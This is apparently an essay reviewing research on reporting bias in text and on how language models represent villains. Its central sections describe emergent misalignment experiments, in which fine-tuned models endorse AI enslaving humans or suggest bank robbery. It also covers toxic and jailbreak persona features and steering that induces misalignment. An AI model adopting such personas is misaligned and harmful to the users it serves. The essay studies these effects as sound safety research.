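Whether these errors persist in larger models is easiest to study with something harmless, such as the colours of objects. In printed books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana", because writers rarely need to say that a banana is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours, and compared the ratings with text and with language models. The models' colours matched the skewed colours in text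 more closely than they matched human judgement. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, counting phrases in books gave the right colour 43.9% of the time, and the best model in the comparison, RoBERTa, was right 42.9% of the time.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues ran the test on much bigger models and got a different result (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022). The table shows accuracy on the objects with one typical colour when the prompt included five worked examples.

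| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase counts from books | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | about 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Across all objects, PaLM's answers moved closer to human judgements as the model grew, and slightly further from the phrase counts. The two studies are therefore compatible. Small models largely repeat the skew in text, while sufficiently large ones can learn the usual colour of bananas even when books mostly mention green ones.

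This is good evidence against the view that a model must treat whatever appears most often in its training text as true. But Liu and colleagues used a prompt that began "It is known that most", which calls for the typical colour. They point out that a model may have learned that writers use unusual colours less often after words like "most". A model could pass this test and still write about green bananas when it continues a story. Similarly, it might correctly state that few dismissed employees turn violent and still make the employee violent when it continues an account of a dismissal.

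A model's expectations are also harder to correct for crime than for the colour of fruit. Text that directly states what colour bananas usually are is a reliable corrective because people get it right, but they are often wrong about whether crime is rising, as the Gallup surveys of Americans show. People's general remarks about crime therefore have a similar skew to crime stories. Official statistics would be a better corrective, but they make up far less of the web than opinions do.

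### Gains and losses in current models

A direct test of a current model would be to ask it how often a certain kind of dispute ends in violence, have it continue many unfinished accounts of such disputes, and compare both results with police records. Asking alone would not be enough, for the same reason that the banana prompt is not enough.

Recent work hints that a negative tilt in text need not become a negative tilt in a model. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. People given the same task rate gains and losses about equally strongly, though they usually give losses more weight when making choices. Eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top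 of the scale and large losses only about halfway from zero to the bottom.

The one base model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same pattern, with an average predicted rating of 41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. That suggests post-training isn't the only cause, although Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary. But when two of the models rated many outcomes side by side, the preference for gains disappeared in one and reversed in the other. It also largely disappeared when the models had to choose between gambles and sure amounts.

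These ratings measure how models describe feelings about money, not how often they expect people to harm each other. A model could give a £5 loss a mild rating and still overestimate how common murder is. But the results do rule out the idea that reading a lot of bad news makes a model weigh everything bad more heavily.

### Retelling a story many times

Retelling experiments, in which each participant passes a story on to the next, test which details a person or model treats as worth keeping. *From Storytelling to Facebook* isolated the effect of a single detail by having 1,080 people in Britain retell stories in chains of three. In one story, an infectious disease breaks out in a fictional American hospital. Half of the chains for that story read that contaminated faeces were the likely source, and the others read a neutral detail instead. If more of one version survives, the detail must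 be responsible.

People in such chains favour negative information. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that they also favour social information over non-social information, and details that fit a stereotype over details that don't.

In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran similar chains with an early version of ChatGPT in place of people. They reused stories from the earlier human experiments, and at each step the model summarised the text from the step before. Its summaries showed biases similar to those of the human participants. They favoured negative over positive information, both in what they kept and in what they added. They also favoured social information and information about threats.

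*Trade-offs* suggests that, since ChatGPT learned from text on the internet, the result shows the same preferences that shape ordinary human writing. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the model expects more harm in the world than there is. A model that had only learned to write useful summaries would also keep the threat, because a good summary of a product report mentions that the product can injure people and omits the colour of the box.

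Newer results are more mixed. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, which they asked to rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They plotted each text's final toxicity or positivity against its starting value. A flat line means that every text ends up at the same value wherever it started, which they call a strong attractor. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, and loose instructions produced stronger attractors than strict ones. Fine-tuning could change both the strength and the position of an attractor, so the training corpus alone doesn't determine how a model drifts in these chains.

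Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Emotional intensity fell, especially for morally charged negative emotions. In a separate test with an invented news report about library renovations, an average of fewer than 9 of 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear.

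This is compatible with the 2023 result, because a chain can keep a threat but lose its emotional tone. For example, it could keep the fact that a man killed his business partner and lose the widow's anger. The studies also used different models and instructions, so they can't show whether newer models are less biased toward keeping threats.

A single summary changes the tone less predictably. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared news interviews with summaries by four somewhat older models. The framing shifted from neutral to negative in roughly 7% to 9% of cases, and from negative to neutral at least as often. All these retelling experiments used finished assistants, so they measure the combined effect of pretraining and post-training.

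### Guessing the genre

Gordon and Van Durme noted that reporting bias varies by genre, and encyclopedias, novels and sports pages each overreport different things. With genre inference, a model can keep a separate set of expectations for each one. The probability it gives to an event e in a context c is then an average over the possible genres g,

P(e | c) = Σ P(e | g, c) P(g | c),

where P(g | c) is how likely each genre is, given the text so far.

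Chambers and Jurafsky's program for learning chains of events shows what can happen without genre inference. Its employment chain mixed being hired and leaving a job with being born, graduating and dying, because many of the careers described in its newspaper text came from obituaries. A reader who recognised the obituaries would not infer that people normally die when they change jobs.

Suppose that a dismissal leads to violence in one thriller in 20 and in one ordinary personnel file in 10,000. A document begins with a dismissal, and the model gives a 1% chance that it is a thriller. Then a cue appears that is 20 times as common in thrillers, such as the employee smiling as he hands back his key card. Later there is a second cue of the same strength, perhaps a remark that the warehouse cameras are broken. If the cues affect only the model's guess about the genre, its expectations change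 like this:

| Text so far | Probability of a thriller | Expected chance of violence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissal only | 1% | 0.06% |
| One cue | 17% | 0.85% |
| Two cues | 80% | 4.0% |

Genre inference keeps a model from overpredicting violence when the context makes the genre clear. A long file of pay records and pension forms would bring the probability that the text is a thriller close to zero, so the model would assign almost no probability to violence, however many thrillers it was trained on.

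The protection is weaker when the context is short or ambiguous. In the first row, a 1% chance that the text is a thriller makes violence six times as likely as in a personnel file, because thrillers are so much more violent. Cues can also be misleading. Real employees sometimes smile when they leave, and real cameras break, so a true account with both details would lead the model to predict a crime. A safety test with a contrived plot may have the same effect.

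A model that correctly identifies a text as a newspaper report can predict the next paragraph well and still misjudge how most disputes end, because even factual genres select which events they describe. People who settle an argument about a fence amicably, for example, rarely ask a legal forum for advice about it. When a user asks an assistant how such an argument is likely to go, forum posts may be the closest match in its training text, and most of them come from people whose arguments went badly.

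A model's own output can strengthen a wrong guess. If the model happens to write an ominous sentence, that sentence becomes evidence about the genre of the text that follows. In the example above, one such sentence raises the expected chance of violence about fourteenfold and also makes a second ominous sentence more likely.

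## How models represent villains

A model continuing a thriller has to predict what a dismissed employee says as well as what he does. If he is the villain, his lines have to suit a man who means harm, so the model must carry that information internally from one sentence to the next. Researchers can now find some of the internal signals that do this and strengthen or weaken them. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether villains in the training text affect how an assistant behaves.

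### Features and steering

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A concept that a person would recognise tends to correspond to a particular combination of these numbers, called a direction, and rarely to a single number.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It approximates the activations h as a weighted sum,

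h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that direction on the current token. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing h accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used an autoencoder with about 262,000 directions for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, of which only about 50 are active on a typical token. With so few active at once, a direction often corresponds to something specific, such as sarcasm or a refusal. Researchers call these directions features.

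Features come without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and work out what they have in common, often with help from another language model. The name is an interpretation and may be wrong. Steering provides a check. Researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes,

h′ = h + αd,

where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If strengthening a supposed sarcasm feature makes the model's replies sarcastic, the name is probably about right, and the feature helps to cause sarcasm. A very large α turns the replies into nonsense, so the steering results for GPT-4o and the four open models below come from settings that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

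### Bad advice that spreads

Researchers have used these tools mainly to study emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training examples to unrelated conversations. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model then said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts Betley's team surveyed before publishing found the result highly unexpected.

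In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

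### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues took four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, using some of the model's own pretraining text.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
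4. They read the passages on which those ten features were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was one the researchers named "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. In pretraining text it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, often in quotations. In chat logs it responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules, especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona.

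The fourth step used WebText, an older collection of web pages, instead of the text used to train the autoencoder. The quotations therefore show what the feature responds to, but not which passages GPT-4o learned it from.

The other nine features mostly involve sarcasm and storytelling, including conflict in fan fiction, sarcastic remarks by fictional characters and understatement in stories. Five of the ten descriptions mention fiction or narrative, and none mentions news or crime reporting. These ten short descriptions are weak evidence that fiction matters more than news for this problem.

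Wang and colleagues' explanation of how bad behaviour spreads is similar to the persona selection model. They propose that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens an existing persona that would give such advice, along with that persona's other habits. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers without showing it any examples. It still became misaligned, although a reward carries far less information than a written answer, which fits the idea that the bad persona was already available. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

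A single villainous persona doesn't explain all the bad behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate about facts, while strengthening a satire feature did make it less accurate. Training on each set of bad advice produced a different mix of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of any single feature.

### Steering four open models

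Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on good answers about medicine, law and security, and another on subtly harmful answers about the same subjects. Comparing the two copies excludes changes that come only from training on medical or legal text.

They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, thirty times each, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The versions trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time, and the others at most 0.4%. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play had become more active, while those for refusals, empathetic language and the assistant's own identity had become less active.

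The researchers took the features that had changed most, chose 126 whose descriptions looked relevant, and used them to steer the well-behaved models. Only 25 produced misalignment. The table shows the strongest feature in each model.

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers with steering | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
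| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

The 62% figure comes from one feature in one model, and in Qwen no single feature matched the effect of fine-tuning. The descriptions are still informative. In the three models where the researchers also steered with random features, those features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected features.

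When researchers turned up its strongest feature, Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, though it sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. Turning down a feature that the researchers named "megalomaniacal declarations" reduced misaligned answers in the badly behaved versions of Gemma 2 to about 1%.

### A million web documents

If these features exist before the harmful fine-tuning, the models most likely learned them in pretraining. To find the kind of text involved, Vetter and colleagues sampled one million web pages from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, taking equal numbers from 24 topics. For 23 of the 25 features, they averaged the feature's activity over each page, ranked the pages by this average and examined the top 1,000.

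Several features were most active on stories, role play and character descriptions about dark, manipulative villains. This was clearest for Gemma 3's jailbreak persona. Domination was another theme, in pages about coercion and submission, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented the harm they did as self-defence.

Other features responded to a style of writing. The sarcasm features were active on mocking, cynical posts about many subjects, and the jailbreak features were active on pages about getting around restrictions. Across all the features, most of the top pages were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral topics, or fan pages about fictional characters.

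A model can therefore learn about a villain without training on the novel he comes from. A fan page may describe his crimes, motives and favourite threats in a few hundred words, and a corpus can contain such pages even if its developer leaves out books. News reports are again not among the main types of page. But the sample came only from web crawls, so it can't show what novels contribute, and because it was split equally between topics, it can't show how common villain pages are.

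### Training on the villain pages

The next experiment tested whether these pages could make an assistant misbehave. Vetter and colleagues chose one feature each in Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama, and started with the 50,000 pages that ranked highest for each feature. They filtered these for quality and misaligned content and had a model write a question that each page might answer. They kept the 1,000 best pairs and made two training sets from them. For one set, GPT-4o-mini tidied up the human-written page but kept its content and tone. For the other, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

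The human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment in any of the three models. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a version of Gemma 3 that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Unedited pages were even less effective, and the models often produced text that looked like a web page instead of an answer.

After training on the synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Gemma 2's misalignment rate was 10.83% after training on the pairs made from Gemma 3's villain pages. When the researchers made pairs from randomly chosen pages instead, Gemma 3's rate was 3.96%. The content of the villain pages therefore mattered, but part of the effect came from how the researchers produced the pairs. Even the most effective synthetic pairs caused much less misalignment than subtly harmful medical advice, which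 had produced a rate of 35% in the same model.

This result limits the claim that text about villains makes assistants villainous. An assistant fine-tuned on 1,000 pages that strongly activate a villain feature can become confused instead of malicious. But the result is weaker evidence about pretraining, where such pages are ordinary documents. A web page is a strange answer to a question, and fine-tuning on such answers may have broken the models' ability to hold a conversation before any change of character could show.

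The experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of model-written wording. *Story Imprinting* hints that the format may not be necessary, because its synthetic stories changed an assistant's behaviour without presenting the bad behaviour as an assistant's answer.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. The synthetic pairs would then only have to select a villain the model already represents. This would explain why a few thousand examples can have such broad effects, and why a model can represent many villains without behaving like any of them.

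The researchers stress that the link they found between features and pages is a correlation. A feature for menacing speech would respond to a villain's monologue even if the model had learned that feature from forum arguments. They also used Dolma 3 as a stand-in for the four models' training data, which the developers haven't published. Testing the link directly would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which the researchers could not afford.

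### When an "evil" direction appears

In a May 2026 study of persona directions, Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed how early in pretraining a model acquires something like a villain. They gave a base model a description of a character called Alex, who was either cruel or kind, and had it continue situations such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They averaged the model's activations separately over the cruel and the kind continuations. They took the difference between the two averages as the "evil" direction, rather than finding it with sparse autoencoders.

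In OLMo-3, the direction had reached about its full effectiveness by roughly 12 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the model's pretraining. If creative writing made up 1.9% of those tokens, as in the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues measured, the model would still have seen about 230 million tokens of it, roughly the length of 2,000 novels. The direction may also have existed earlier, because the method can't detect it until a model can write coherent sentences.

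The researchers also extracted the direction from dialogues and from short stories. They steered the finished base model with each version and had a judge score its output for evil from 0 to 100. Without steering, the average scores were below 2. The table shows how much steering raised them.

| Source of the direction | Character descriptions | Dialogues | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
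| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

The direction from stories had its largest effect on dialogues, where it worked at least as well as the direction from dialogues. The model's representation of cruelty in stories can therefore affect how it writes conversations, as the worry about fiction assumes. But the average increases were modest, and individual answers varied widely. The three directions were only loosely similar, so a model may have several overlapping representations of evil.

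Most of the evil in the steered text was instrumental, meaning that the character did harm to get something. Sadism, or harm for pleasure, became more common early in pretraining, both in OLMo-3 and in a second open model, Apertus. In Apertus, unlike in OLMo-3, evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant after post-training.

### Villains from a cartoon

The personas in these experiments are seldom subtle. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4o answers like a comically evil character when influenced by the toxic persona feature. One Gemma 2 feature led the model to describe a united world "all worshipping me". Vetter and colleagues found that most of the features that caused misalignment involved pursuing power and treating ethics as an obstacle. The Victorian antagonists in Carroll and colleagues' survey had similar traits.

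People who cheat or injure others in ordinary life rarely announce a plan to rule the world. When a model writes a villain who does, the style probably comes more from fiction, satire and internet role play than from court reports or personal accounts of abuse.

The research methods probably exaggerate this. One of the standard test questions is what the model would do as ruler of the world, which encourages answers fit for a supervillain. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so they could easily have missed quietly self-serving advice. The cruel Alex is described as treating life as a chessboard and enjoying the pain he causes, so a direction extracted from that description will lean toward melodrama. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that some finished assistants also reduce villains to simple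 aggression when a user asks for one.

### The persona-collapse objection

On the villain account, a misaligned model has taken on a reasonably coherent bad character. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general ability to represent characters, which they call persona-model collapse.

In one study, researchers gave models a psychological questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It had 30 scored items, each rated from 0 to 5. The original versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 first answered as eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer, a vengeful prison guard and a cult lieutenant. These characters scored low on care and fairness. The same models then answered as themselves after fine-tuning on insecure code had made them misaligned.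 They still scored high on care and fairness, and their scores for the other concerns had mostly risen. None of the eight characters matched the misaligned models' pattern of scores.

The fine-tuned model rates nearly every moral concern as important, so it seems to have lost distinctions between them rather than acquired a villain's preferences. If fine-tuning had simply replaced the assistant with a villain, its ratings should have looked more like a villain's.

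However, all eight characters were openly cruel. The experiment included no villains who pretend to be good, such as a con man who would claim on a questionnaire to care deeply about fairness. The pattern was also weaker in Qwen3, and a fourth model, Qwen3.5, kept a clearly differentiated profile after the same fine-tuning.

Costa and Vicente also had the models answer as 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave extreme answers (0 or 5) 73% of the time, up from 19%. Across four models, a measure of how consistently a character answered the same question fell by 75% on average. But training on secure code also reduced this measure by 60% and raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%, so much of the change comes from fine-tuning on code, whether or not it is secure. The misaligned models showed no clear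 loss on a general knowledge test, so they had not simply become less capable.

After harmful training, the activations for different characters in Qwen3 varied along fewer directions, about 10% fewer at the final layer. Moving every character the same distance toward evil would not change this number, so the drop suggests that the characters had become less distinct. This result comes from one training run of one model. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could shift toward a villain and lose the distinctions between its characters at the same time.

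### Villain or damage

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time, as a self-aware villain might. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice never chose it, though they gave many harmful answers. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model its own harmful answers, each beside an alternative, it picked its own only 14% of the time. This model could be hypocritical or lying, or it could have no settled character.

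Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that resembled the training data, as measured by the original model's activations. Models instructed to act evil showed no such pattern on average, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general villain persona. But among the four models tested, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness under the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The lowest figure was for OLMo, and it was almost the same as OLMo's correlation after fine-tuning.

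Li and colleagues have stronger evidence against a single shared villain representation. They extracted a misalignment direction from a version of OLMo trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice. The medical version's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing that version's own misalignment direction reduced them to 1.3%.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on advice written in an explicitly evil character. The models became strongly misaligned with almost no loss on a general knowledge test, whereas training on ordinary wrong advice reduced their knowledge and caused hardly any misalignment. A model can therefore learn a villainous character without becoming less capable. This doesn't show that insecure code or bad advice works the same way in experiments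 where it does cause broad misalignment.

The speed of recovery also supports the villain account. After training on insecure code had misaligned a model, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. So few examples seem unlikely to rebuild a badly damaged set of characters, though they might be enough to hide the damage on the test questions.

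Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that could separate the two accounts. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for a range of characters, then test it on new characters and questions. If the model became misaligned while its other characters stayed distinct and consistent, misalignment would not require damage to the characters. If preserving the characters also prevented misalignment, their collapse would probably be part of the cause.

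An easier test would be to use steering to weaken the toxic persona feature in a misaligned model, then repeat the questionnaire. If harmful answers disappeared but the tour guide's ratings still swung between 0 and 5, the toxic persona and the unstable ratings would be separate effects of the same training. A fairer comparison of moral profiles would need to include villains who lie about their values.

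## Condemned villains and the effect of post-training

A novel with a poisoner usually also has a widow, a detective and a judge, who make it clear that poisoning people is wrong. A model that learns to write the poisoner's lines also learns to write theirs. If authors reliably condemn their villains, a model might learn as much decency as malice from fiction.

### The case for fiction as a moral teacher

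Writers make villains easy to recognise. The antagonists in the survey of Victorian novels were domineering and disagreeable, and readers disliked them. Word choice also conveys judgement, as when a writer calls a killing "murder". Pretraining rewards a model for predicting these judgements as well as the deeds. For example, when a character cheats a widow out of her house, other characters seldom praise him for it, so a model that gave praise a high probability would predict the text badly.

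Villains are also scarce. For *Too Good to be Bad*, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and Sun Yat-Sen University took 54,591 character portrayals from an existing collection of fictional scenes and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each one on a four-level moral scale.

| Level | Who belongs there | Share of portrayals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 23.6% |
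| 2 | Good people with flaws or questionable methods | 46.3% |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first and may manipulate others | 27.5% |
| 4 | Villains, who set out to harm others or cause chaos | 2.6% |

Characters in the top two levels outnumber villains by 27 to one. A model that behaved like a typical character in this collection would mean well and make mistakes. But egoists, who make up more than a quarter of the portrayals, could also teach a model bad habits. More scenes have a negative tone (47.3%) than a positive one (31.8%), so the characters evidently run into plenty of trouble even though few of them are villains. These shares are rough, because they depend on one model's labels and the researchers had discarded scenes with little context.

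### How stories end

The psychologist Dolf Zillmann explained in the 1970s why audiences might want villains to lose. According to his disposition theory, viewers constantly judge what characters do. They come to like the characters they approve of and hope good things happen to them, and they hope bad things happen to the characters they dislike. Viewers enjoy a story more when it ends the way they hoped, so writers have a reason to supply poetic justice, an ending in which people get what they deserve.

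Zillmann and Jennings Bryant tested part of this in 1975 with a filmed fairy tale about a good prince who gets the chance to punish a bad one. Children saw him punish his enemy too mildly, fairly or too harshly. Seven- and eight-year-olds enjoyed the fair version most, while four-year-olds enjoyed the story more as the punishment got harsher. The older children's enjoyment therefore depended on the punishment being proportionate as well as on seeing the bad prince suffer.

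Audiences don't always get such endings. In 2016 Andrew Reagan and colleagues traced the emotional arcs of 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg by averaging the happiness scores of the words in a moving window. They found six basic shapes, three ending on a rise and three on a fall. Books with some of the falling shapes were among the most downloaded. But a passage in which a murderer hangs is full of unhappy words, so this method can score a just ending as a sad one.

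In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by asking people trained in English or story analysis to label the plots of recent films. Of the human-written plots, 14.6% were a steady fall into ruin and 9.3% were a fall into ruin with a temporary recovery along the way. A third kind, a rise that ends in a sudden fall, adds to the share that end badly. However, the labels follow the main character's fortunes, so a story in which a thief retires rich counts as having a happy ending.

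No one seems to have counted on a large scale how often villains are caught or defeated. Disposition theory gives a good reason to expect such endings in popular stories, but the studies of story arcs can't confirm it.

### Teaching an agent with stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in 2016 that machines could learn human values from stories. Programmers can't list everything that decent people avoid doing, but a culture's stories take much of it for granted. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) introduced their system, Quixote. It works in four steps:

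1. People recruited online write short accounts of how a familiar situation goes.
2. An earlier program, Scheherazade, merges the accounts into a plot graph, which records the usual events and the order they come in.
3. Quixote converts the graph into a reward signal, which gives the agent points for following the usual course and penalises it for departing from it.
4. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

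In Riedl and Harrison's example, a robot has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible, and the fastest way is to rob the pharmacy. People who describe a trip to the pharmacy mention queueing and paying, so a robot rewarded for following their accounts would queue and pay too.

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, tested the system in Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery. According to *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), agents trained with rewards from stories followed social norms better than agents trained without those rewards. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) objects that stories may not contain enough detail to teach something as complicated as driving.

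Quixote's success is weak evidence about novels in a pretraining corpus, because its stories are unusual. Riedl and Harrison paid people to describe the ordinary behaviour that writers normally leave out, which removes much of the reporting bias. A thriller about a pharmacy would be far more likely than these stories to include a robbery.

A follow-up, *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), notes that stories show bad behaviour as well as good and very rarely state the norm involved. It therefore starts with children's stories written to teach good conduct. It uses the American comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, in which one boy always behaves badly and the other always behaves well, so every picture comes with a moral label, which few adult novels provide.

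### Antiheroes, avengers and unfinished news

Innovation Toronto's *using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* explains that Quixote rewards an agent for acting like the protagonist rather than the antagonist. This rule works well for a story about a trip to the pharmacy but badly for Patricia Highsmith's *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, whose protagonist murders a rich acquaintance, takes over his life and gets away with it. Highsmith tells the story so closely from Ripley's point of view that many readers hope he will escape.

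Ripley is also hard for disposition theory to explain, because the theory predicts that readers will turn against a murderer. The media scholar Arthur Raney suggested in 2004 that people often decide to like a character because they recognize him as the hero from familiar plots, and only then find excuses for what he does. If a model picks up the same habit from fiction, it may learn that the main character is held to looser rules.

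Avengers pose a harder problem, because their stories do deliver poetic justice. The hero of *The Count of Monte Cristo* spends years deceiving and ruining the men who had him imprisoned, and readers have sided with him since the 1840s. His story condemns treachery, but it also presents deceit and cruelty as fair treatment for people who deserve them. An assistant that learned this would be safe only while it correctly judged who deserved such treatment.

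Heroes' violence has a similar effect. In the television study of the 1990s, "good" characters began many of the violent incidents, and about 70% of violent scenes showed no remorse, criticism or punishment at the time. The villain's punishment may come in the last few minutes of a program or the last chapter of a book. Developers often split long books into pieces for training, so a model may learn from a passage containing the crime without the ending in its context.

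This separation is routine in news reports. An article published the day after a murder describes the killing and perhaps an arrest. If there is a verdict, it may come a year later in a different article, which the model is trained on as an unrelated document. American police solved about half of the murders committed in 2021. Reporters still convey that murder is wrong, through the word "murder" and the grief of the people they interview, but they can't promise that the murderer will be punished.

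Most fiction and news teaches language models which acts people condemn. More worryingly, it also teaches them exceptions, because it so often excuses harm done by a sympathetic person with a grievance.

### Knowing a norm and following it

A model could learn all these norms perfectly and still produce a villain. It might give a 99% probability to the neighbours condemning a fraud once they discover it, but that doesn't determine the probability it gives to a particular character committing the fraud. The model's behaviour therefore depends on whether it is writing the neighbours' lines or the character's.

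A con man has to understand honesty well to imitate it. Poetic justice can make wrongdoing easier to predict, because a story that ends with a liar being exposed must include his lies in earlier chapters. A model that has learned this plot will write the lies when it plays the liar, and will also predict that he gets caught.

Costa and Vicente, and Weckauff and colleagues, studied models with emergent misalignment. Some of these models could still tell good conduct from bad when asked about it, but gave harmful answers elsewhere.

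Quixote closes this gap by rewarding the agent for behavior that the stories present as right. Pretraining has no such step, since it rewards a model equally for accurately predicting a murderer's next line and a judge's. Post-training does reward particular behavior, so it could turn a model's knowledge of a norm into a disposition to follow it.

### Conflict before and after post-training

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the same model before and after post-training. They cut off human-written short stories partway through, had versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue them, and compared the continuations with the original text. A classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence. The table shows the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

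| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors in stories with identical openings. This is some of the most direct evidence that pretraining can bias a model toward conflict. Li and colleagues think this is probably because emotional genres are overrepresented in web text, but they didn't test this by changing the training data. The base model's style also varied about six times as much between stories as the human authors' did, so some of the conflict may have come from the model losing track of the story rather than from the amount of conflict in its training data.

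Post-training more than reversed the base model's tilt toward conflict, and the post-trained versions' continuations contained less than half as much conflict as the human text. Part of the drop may come from the prompt, because the post-trained versions received an instruction to continue the story and the base model received only the story. Sadness and warmth changed much less than conflict, so post-training seems to have reduced conflict between people more than unhappiness in general.

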